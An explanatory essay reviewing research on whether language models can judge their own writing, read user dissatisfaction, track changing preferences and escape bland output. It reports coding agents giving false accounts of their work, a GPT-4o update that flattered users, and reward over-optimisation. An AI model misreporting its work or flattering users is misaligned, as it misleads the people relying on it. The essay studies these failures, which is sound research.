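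Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results may reflect only a general sensitivity to anything odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Two of the models that had detected real injections often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. This weakens the evidence that the models were reporting on their activations, though it doesn't show that introspection is impossible.

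### From an internal state to a reader's reaction

A reader's disappointment, unlike an injected concept, is a state outside the model. It depends on the text, what the reader hoped for and what she has read before, and the model has no special access to any of these. Even perfect introspection, which could reveal what the model meant to write and how sure it was of each word, might not reveal that the reader would be bored. Another model that understood the reader better would be a better critic.

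Judging a draft can also require the kind of reasoning that false-belief tasks test. Suppose a model writes a story whose narrator turns out to be a ghost. The model may have planned this from the start, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models settle on a topic before they write their first word. To tell whether the twist works, the model has to set aside what it knows and work out what a reader believes at each point in the story. Models can fail at this kind of reasoning, as GPT-4o did with Mary's purchase. It would help to have the story judged by a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the plan, but the copy would still have the same taste.

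Researchers could test directly whether a model can tell that its own output is poor, using a method from work on calibration. The model would write stories and forecast what percentage of readers would prefer each one to a rival story, and the researchers would compare the forecasts with readers' choices. It would also make forecasts for pairs of stories it hadn't written. If its forecasts were accurate for those pairs but too high for its own stories, the model would be able to predict readers' preferences well enough but would still overrate its own work.

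## Can a model tell from people's reactions that it is failing them?

A model that overrates its own draft may still find out from the reader that something is wrong. The reader's next message is evidence about a state the model can't observe, much as Maxi's walk to a cupboard is evidence about what he believes. Most reactions have more than one explanation:

| What the person does | How it could signal failure | What else it could mean |
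|---|---|---|
| Asks again in other words | The answer missed the point | She has thought of a better question |
| Corrects a detail | The answer was wrong | She has changed her mind |
| Complains | The answer disappointed her | The task itself is frustrating |
| Says thanks | She is being polite before giving up | She is satisfied |
| Edits the draft | She had to repair it | The draft was good enough to build on |
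| Stops replying | She has given up | She has what she needed |

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot for a toast to read at her father's retirement dinner, and mentions that he drove buses for thirty years and hates fuss. The chatbot writes two pages that compare him to a lighthouse. Priya replies, "Thanks, that's lovely! I might just say a few words on the night."

Priya wanted something to read out, and now she plans not to read anything, even though her reply, taken literally, is praise. To notice the problem, the chatbot has to remember her goal, see that she has abandoned it, and recognise that polite people say thanks even for a speech they won't use. To fix it, the chatbot also has to connect her reply with her earlier remark about fuss.

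Some invented numbers show how much each part of her reply reveals. Suppose there is a 30% chance beforehand that the toast disappoints her. If 40% of disappointed people say thanks, compared with 60% of satisfied people, her thanks lowers the chance only to 22%. If 30% of disappointed people then drop their plan to read the toast, compared with 5% of satisfied people, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(disappointed | reply) = (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63.

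She may just be nervous about reading aloud, so the chatbot shouldn't tell her she is disappointed. But it could offer her a plain three-line version.

### How common is feedback, and can models detect it?

For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models. After filtering, 223 conversations remained, and 77 of them contained a total of 101 cases of explicit feedback. Users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times and said it was wrong without explaining why 13 times. They praised it only 9 times. This makes sense, because thanks are less likely than a correction to get the user a better answer.

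Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on the definition. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 search another public collection, WildChat, for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. It found such signs in about 12.8% of the conversations with more than one exchange. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short, though someone else might consider it simply the next step.

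Models from 2023 and 2024 detected feedback poorly. Mixtral, the open model Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, detected 58% of the cases, and 43% of its detections were correct. In Liu and colleagues' fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected 36%, and 61% of its detections were correct. Some of the errors are debatable, and people don't always agree on what counts as feedback. In Shi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4's agreement with the annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

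All these tests compare a model with outside readers, who see only the text. If an annotator and a model both mistook Priya's reply for praise, the model's answer would count as correct. Testing whether a model can detect hidden disappointment requires asking the users themselves.

### When users report their own dissatisfaction

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The task was to tell from each of 824 user messages whether the user had marked the response before it. The score is roughly the share of detections that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Users had marked 17.8% of the 824 responses, so random guessing would score about that much.

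GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message and 19.9% when it also saw the response the user was reacting to. A much smaller network, trained on some of the labels, scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from the chatbot's response alone, so for that network the user's reaction was hardly more informative than the response.

Individual cases show why the task is hard. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received ten and then wrote "5 more", yet was dissatisfied. In Japanese conversations the researchers collected separately, a user told the chatbot it had the wrong television programme but did not mark its response as dissatisfying.

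Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, perhaps because a sudden change of style is informative. The comparison did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, though those samples were very small. The English sample is small too, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both training and test data, which may have inflated the trained networks' scores.

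Knowing the person could help a model interpret their reactions. A curt reply from someone who always writes curtly probably doesn't mean the answer annoyed them, and a person who gives a three out of five may be as satisfied as someone else who gives a five. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) therefore introduces an evaluator that estimates a user's satisfaction from their earlier conversations and adjusts for how they tend to score.

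### Does learning from feedback help?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three base models on 8,448 examples of positive feedback. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But base models haven't learned to answer requests, so training on almost any set of decent chatbot answers might have produced a similar gain.

Liu and colleagues included better controls. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. It wrote some from scratch and others using that feedback. They then trained small models on the new answers. The table shows the results for one of these models, Vicuna 7B, with requests from WildChat.

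| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Requests with negative feedback, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Requests with negative feedback, answered using it | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the feedback helped on short questions but hurt on harder ones. Mistral 7B scored 51.7 on WildBench with answers written from scratch and 31.8 with answers that used the feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely. Praise also did not reliably show that an answer was good, because some users thanked the model for helping with requests it should have refused.

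Shi and colleagues reported clearer gains. GPT-4 summarised what each user had wanted and wrote a response to match. Training on these responses raised the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 on a general benchmark from 24.3% to 34.9%. But training on GPT-4's answers to ordinary prompts, with no user feedback, raised it to 32.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from GPT-4's answers and only a little from the users' reactions.

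Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that using models as judges hides the value of user feedback. They had two models, without further training, revise real answers that users had objected to. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the objection and 89% with it. Qwen3 8B improved from 26% to 53%. For the cases where only the revision that used the feedback fixed the problem, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, allowing it to declare a tie. It chose the one that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen3's.

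These results are less certain than they look, because a model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its agreement with human checks was only 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its agreement was 0.81 on technical answers in which the researchers had planted errors. On those answers, feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen3. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped, but less, so a reply like Priya's could be useful even though it doesn't say what was wrong with the toast.

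The planted errors also help to explain why a model needs the reader, whose objections are most useful for the errors that the model is worst at judging. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash recognised the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for errors it needed feedback to fix. The study provides less evidence about taste, because the errors planted in creative writing often did not spoil it.

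### Coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs commands for a developer, who rarely specifies everything in advance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 27% of these cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often after a request that left something unspecified. For example, a developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly.

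Only 9% of cases had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The study counted only mistakes that a developer objected to, so it missed any that an agent fixed before the developer complained. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely notice their own mistakes.

Developers' tone is a weak guide to whether the work succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 849 messages in which users disputed an agent's false account of its work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, against 18% in a comparison sample, but just over half were neutral. An agent that looked only for frustration would miss many of these disputes. Some dissatisfied messages also contained useful information. In one, the user reported that the code was "still failing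 in CI" (the project's automatic tests) and offered to move to a Windows computer to investigate.

An agent that can read the project's files can also see what the developer did with its work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher for success, yet Tang and colleagues report that only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version. Developers may discard code for reasons other than quality, but a low survival rate is a warning sign that may not appear in the conversation. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests agents with simulated users and separately measures how much correction an agent needed and whether the finished code works.

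### Keeping track of what someone prefers

A model also has to apply what it has learned about a person when that becomes relevant again. PrefEval, a test described in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), puts unrelated conversations between a preference and the request it affects. People may also reveal preferences without stating them. In an example from *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a user plans to try gym workouts, later can't stick to them, and then reports that a dance class feels great. A remembered preference doesn't always apply, so *PairPref* (2026) pairs situations in which a preference should affect the answer with situations in which the same preference should not.

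*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a user's preference has changed. In one example, a woman likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after she becomes a chief executive. She mentions the new job without saying that her preference has changed. Models received six months of simulated conversations and had to choose the most suitable of five replies. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time.

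Outdated preferences explain only a small part of the errors. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the reply that fitted the old one 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly. Their accuracy was 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Scores were low on both partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

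An experiment with two newer models gives stronger evidence that models fail to infer changes in preferences. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% when given the full history. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

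When annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier, though, because the researchers had already picked out the evidence. Preferences also change more often in the benchmark than they typically do in real life. In Li and colleagues' survey of 160 people, only 17.5% of planned experiences clearly changed the related preferences, while 59% of the benchmark's questions involve a change. A model that predicted no change after most events would be realistic but would do badly on the benchmark.

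### When people say nothing

Don-Yehiya and colleagues could not use about two-thirds of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M because the user sent one message and left after the reply. Some of those users had what they needed and others had probably given up. *TRACE* (2026) treats leaving abruptly as a sign of dissatisfaction, but a person may also do so after a perfect answer.

Dissatisfied people who stay silent are hard to count, because counting them means asking people who have chosen not to say anything. The best hint comes from a 2019 chatbot. Annotators found 48 errors in 100 of its conversations but only 11 cases of user feedback, so users did not comment on most of the errors. This may overstate how often dissatisfied users stay silent with current chatbots, because not every error bothers the user and people comment more often in recent conversations.

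If most disappointed people say nothing, silence reveals little. Suppose that 30% of answers disappoint, that one in five disappointed users complains, and that satisfied users never do. Then

*P*(disappointed | no complaint) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26.

The chance of disappointment has barely fallen from 30%. A developer who counted complaints would find a failure rate of only 6%. Some failures also go unreported more often than others. Tang and colleagues note that developers are more likely to object when an agent breaks an explicit rule than when it leaves a small bug they can fix themselves.

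A deployed model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can adapt to a complaint only while the complaint is in its context, which includes the current conversation and any stored notes that the system supplies. After the conversation ends, even a clear complaint has no effect on the model unless it was saved in those notes or developers later train on it.

Stored notes help only if they record the right thing. If Priya's chatbot noted that she had found the toast lovely, it would probably write her next speech in the same style. Li and colleagues tested a system that took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences. With GPT-6 Astra, the system scored 21.5% from its notes and 27% from the conversations themselves. With Gemini 4 Argon, it scored 42% from its notes and 58% from the conversations.

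## Why would a model produce work it can judge to be poor?

A model may have the information needed to identify a draft as weak and still write it. It might rate an ending as predictable when asked for a review, then write the same ending when asked for a story. This may be partly because learning what people like is different from being trained to provide it.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

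This distinction comes from an older debate about whether a very capable AI would do what its makers meant. In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, described a genie that knows what a wish means but doesn't care. Programmers have to give a system its goal before it can understand human values. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the system may later understand exactly what they intended and still pursue the goal they wrote.

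Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had weakened part of this worry. He separated the problem of specifying human values in a form a machine can use from the problem of getting a machine to pursue them. MIRI researchers had illustrated the first problem with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after being told to fill a cauldron. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to an ordinary person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, and that anyone could get its judgment by asking. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

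Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, said in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it preferred. Another critic pointed out that a program could "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answered what was good, which would not make an AI safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack the context that a language model already has. One commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences without having any.

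A year later, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour, arguing that language models usually do what their users mean rather than merely understanding it. Vojta Kovarik had granted in the same discussion that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but he doubted that this would survive much stronger optimisation.

Creative writing is a small-scale test of both problems. Developers can ask a model to rate stories, and they can train a model to write stories that get high ratings. The ratings may be wrong, and the training can fail even if they are usually right.

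### Ordinary text, one word at a time

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a writer wrote, whether or not the writing was good. After a dull opening, the best prediction is usually more dull prose. A base model could therefore represent the difference between a good story and a poor one, and use that representation to continue the poor one convincingly. Post-training can steer the model toward better text, but only to the extent that the reward signals score better text higher.

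A model also writes one token at a time and cannot take back what it has written. It commits to an opening before working out whether a good ending follows, while a judge sees the whole story. Suppose a story depends on three choices, such as its narrator, secret and final scene, and each independently works 70% of the time. All three will work in 34% of first drafts (0.7³). If the writer could spot each failed choice and retry it once, each would work 91% of the time, and all three would work in 75% of stories.

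Reasoning models can write and discard drafts before they answer, so this limit affects them less than it did earlier chatbots. But they still have to spot which choice made a draft fail, and reinforcement learning on mathematics may give them little practice at doing that in a story.

### Optimising a flawed reward

Training against a reward model can give a writing model bad habits even if the reward model scores most stories correctly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect. They used a large reward model in place of human readers and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. When they optimised answers against a smaller model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

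One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, they found that the large model's score was close to

*d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would typically write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 would give *d* = 3 and a score of only 0.75.

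Selection at first favours answers that are better in ways the reward model can detect, then increasingly favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. If a reward model slightly overvalues similes, heavy optimisation will produce a page full of them. The writing model might identify the excess if asked, but it was trained on the reward model's scores rather than its own assessment. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The experiment used another model in place of human judges throughout, so it does not show at what point real readers' ratings would have started to fall.

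### The pull of the familiar

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why post-trained models give such similar answers. People who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text, even between answers of equal quality. If *q* is an answer's quality and *p* is its probability under the base model, their ratings behave like

*r* = *q* + α ln *p*,

where α is the strength of the preference for the familiar. Tuning on human preferences usually raises this rating while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the model that strikes the best balance gives each answer a probability proportional to

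*p*^(1 + α/β) · e^(*q*/β).

When α is positive, the exponent on *p* is greater than 1, so common answers become more common. The effect can be large even if the raters' bias is small, because β is often small too. Suppose that a story has four possible endings that readers would like equally, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The exponent is then 3:

| Ending | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
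|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 64% |
| Second | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 20% | 8% |
| Fourth | 10% | 1% |

The fourth ending is as good as the first, but the model now almost never writes it. A reader may not mind this in one story, but after fifty they will find the next one predictable. The raters could not detect this because they compared only a few answers at a time.

The model may still be able to write the other endings. Zhang and colleagues found that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse when they asked for several answers, each with its probability, as when they asked for a single answer. So a model's usual answer can be a poor guide to what it can write.

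### Training on approval

Training on users' approval can also reward a model for misleading them. If a user shares a weak poem and rates praise above criticism, training on those ratings favours praise. The model may then leave out the poem's faults even if it can identify them, a behaviour known as sycophancy.

OpenAI described such a case involving a GPT-4o update, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

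Before its release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The account shows that a developer can have a warning about poor output and give more weight to a measure of approval, but not whether the model could have recognised its own flattery.

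### Choosing among edits

If a model can write better than it usually does, a good judge should be able to find its better work. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* tested this with a reward model trained on professional edits. Experts had edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, making about eight edits per paragraph, and the original and edited versions each had a quality score from 1 to 10. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these pairs to train the reward model, a small network, both to score a single paragraph and to pick the better of two.

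They compared it with general models on several kinds of pairs of texts. In one example, a language model preferred its own version of a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and praised that version for its clarity and emotional depth. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the text labelled as better. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Acclaimed author or AI imitation | AI draft or edited version | Acclaimed author or student imitation | AI texts compared by the public |
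|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| o1 | 25.8 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 |
| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |

GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the acclaimed author's paragraph 92.5% of the time. It could evidently tell the two kinds of prose apart, but it preferred the one the researchers had labelled as worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote half of the imitations, so GPT-4o was not simply favouring its own text. However, nobody had compared these particular pairs, and the researchers assumed that the acclaimed author's paragraph was better.

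A detector of AI text matched the reward model's 99.8%, which makes that score less impressive. When both texts were by people, the detector did no better than chance, while the reward model scored 67.3%. But o1 and o3 matched that score without any training on edits, perhaps partly because they recognised published work. The reward model did no better than chance at predicting the public's choices, so what it had learned from professional editors did not carry over to popular taste.

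For the main experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to list the weak phrases in a paragraph, rewrite each one and insert the replacements. The original models wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, and the trained models produced 20 edits of each. The reward model scored them all. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each paragraph, with three writers judging each set. The highest-scoring edit ranked best, with an average rank of 1.58, followed by a randomly chosen edit at 2.09 and the first draft at 2.26.

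A random edit was only slightly better than the first draft, even though the researchers had already removed edits that scored below the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing the highest-scoring edit. One first draft, about a father's faith in his child's writing, ended by comparing the memory to a compass, while the highest-scoring edit ended with "I swear I can still hear him now."

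Larger gaps in score also matched writers' preferences more often. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when two versions differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

The judge in this experiment was a separate network that had learned from experts. The researchers did not let GPT-4o choose among its own edits, but its score of 37.8% on edited drafts suggests that it would have chosen badly. In this case, GPT-4o's poor first drafts were partly due to a poor standard, so they can't be explained as a failure to apply a good one.

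Better phrasing may also leave a larger weakness in place. The researchers retrained the reward model with 180 paragraphs by award-winning authors and creative writing students, then used it to score new texts. When the prompt was a short summary, language models had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. When the prompt described the scene in detail, the best models of early 2025 reached about 7.0, while students working from the same details reached 8.6. The gap between people and models comes partly from the training data, in which the researchers had scored the award-winning paragraphs 10 and the students' 7.5. Those training scores don't explain as easily why models did better with detailed prompts. That improvement suggests that these models had trouble finding something worth writing about.

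### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on its own judgments, without human editors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote four answers to each prompt, then compared every pair four times, with the order of the answers reversed in half of the comparisons. Answers that won more comparisons earned more reward. Each verdict also earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with the overall ranking or −1 for contradicting it, so the model learned to judge as well as to write.

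In GPT-4o's comparisons, the trained model's stories had a win rate of 61.5% against the original's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark also judged by a model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Qwen3 received no outside information about which answers were good. If the gains are real, the original model must have been writing answers that it would have ranked below others it could write.

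The study reports no ratings by people, so it doesn't show whether the model's taste improved. Even before this training, Qwen3's stories had a win rate of 81% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, as judged by GPT-4o. That verdict may be sound, or it may reflect a preference that readers don't share. The trained model's stories were also about 21% longer than the original's, and model judges often favour longer text. Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave similar verdicts to GPT-4o, but they checked this only on summaries, and two models from the same developer may have the same biases.

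The reward for judging has a related weakness, because a judge can earn it by applying a poor standard consistently. For example, a judge that always chose the story with more adjectives would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and earn the full reward every time. Rewarding consistency did seem to help, since the model did worse when the researchers removed this reward, but GPT-4o again judged the stories and summaries.

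The study also contains a small example of over-optimisation, in which training made summaries longer because the model's own verdicts favoured length. The study's standard method limits this by comparing only answers of similar length and giving shorter winners more credit. When the researchers removed this rule, the average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few rounds of training, while with the rule it stayed at around 600.

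A stronger test would have readers compare stories the model wrote before and after training. It would also check whether the trained model agrees with readers more often about stories it did not write. If readers preferred the new stories but the model's agreement with them had not improved, the training would have taught the model to use its existing judgment when writing.

### Does taste require choosing what to try?

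Selecting edits and training on verdicts both assume that a better signal about quality will produce better work. A rival hypothesis is that taste also requires control over one's own exploration. On this view, training strengthens the judgments a learner makes while working toward a result, so a cook learns more about menus by planning one and seeing which plates come back full than by only following recipes. A language model can't influence what it learns from until post-training, and by then pretraining may have limited what it can still learn.

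The hypothesis does not require a perfect reward. People develop taste from noisy, incomplete feedback, so the lack of a reliable score for stories need not be the main obstacle. The hypothesis would also explain why approval might produce competent work but not original work, since an original writer or scientist sometimes has to disagree with the people giving approval.

There is little direct evidence that controlling its own output during learning helps a model write better. In an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements. This shows that control can matter for learning, but guiding a paw is a very different skill from judging a story. Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of language models.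 Their neural networks played the game Overcooked, and learned much more about a partner when they could decide which job the partner did. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained language models treat their own text differently from other text and settle on a topic in advance, but they did not test whether this improves the writing.

The editing study, however, is evidence that at least some taste can be learned passively. Its reward model never chose what to write or read, yet it learned enough from 1,000 edited paragraphs to make choices that professional writers mostly agreed with. But it only had to choose between versions of a paragraph whose subject was already fixed. Control would be most likely to matter in choosing the subject, which is also where the detailed prompts helped the newest models.

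An experiment modelled on the kitten experiment could distinguish between the two views. One copy of a model would choose its own subjects and decide which drafts to abandon, and a reward model would score the results. A second copy would train on the same subjects, drafts and scores without making any of the choices. If readers liked new stories by both copies equally, making the choices would have added nothing beyond the reward signal.
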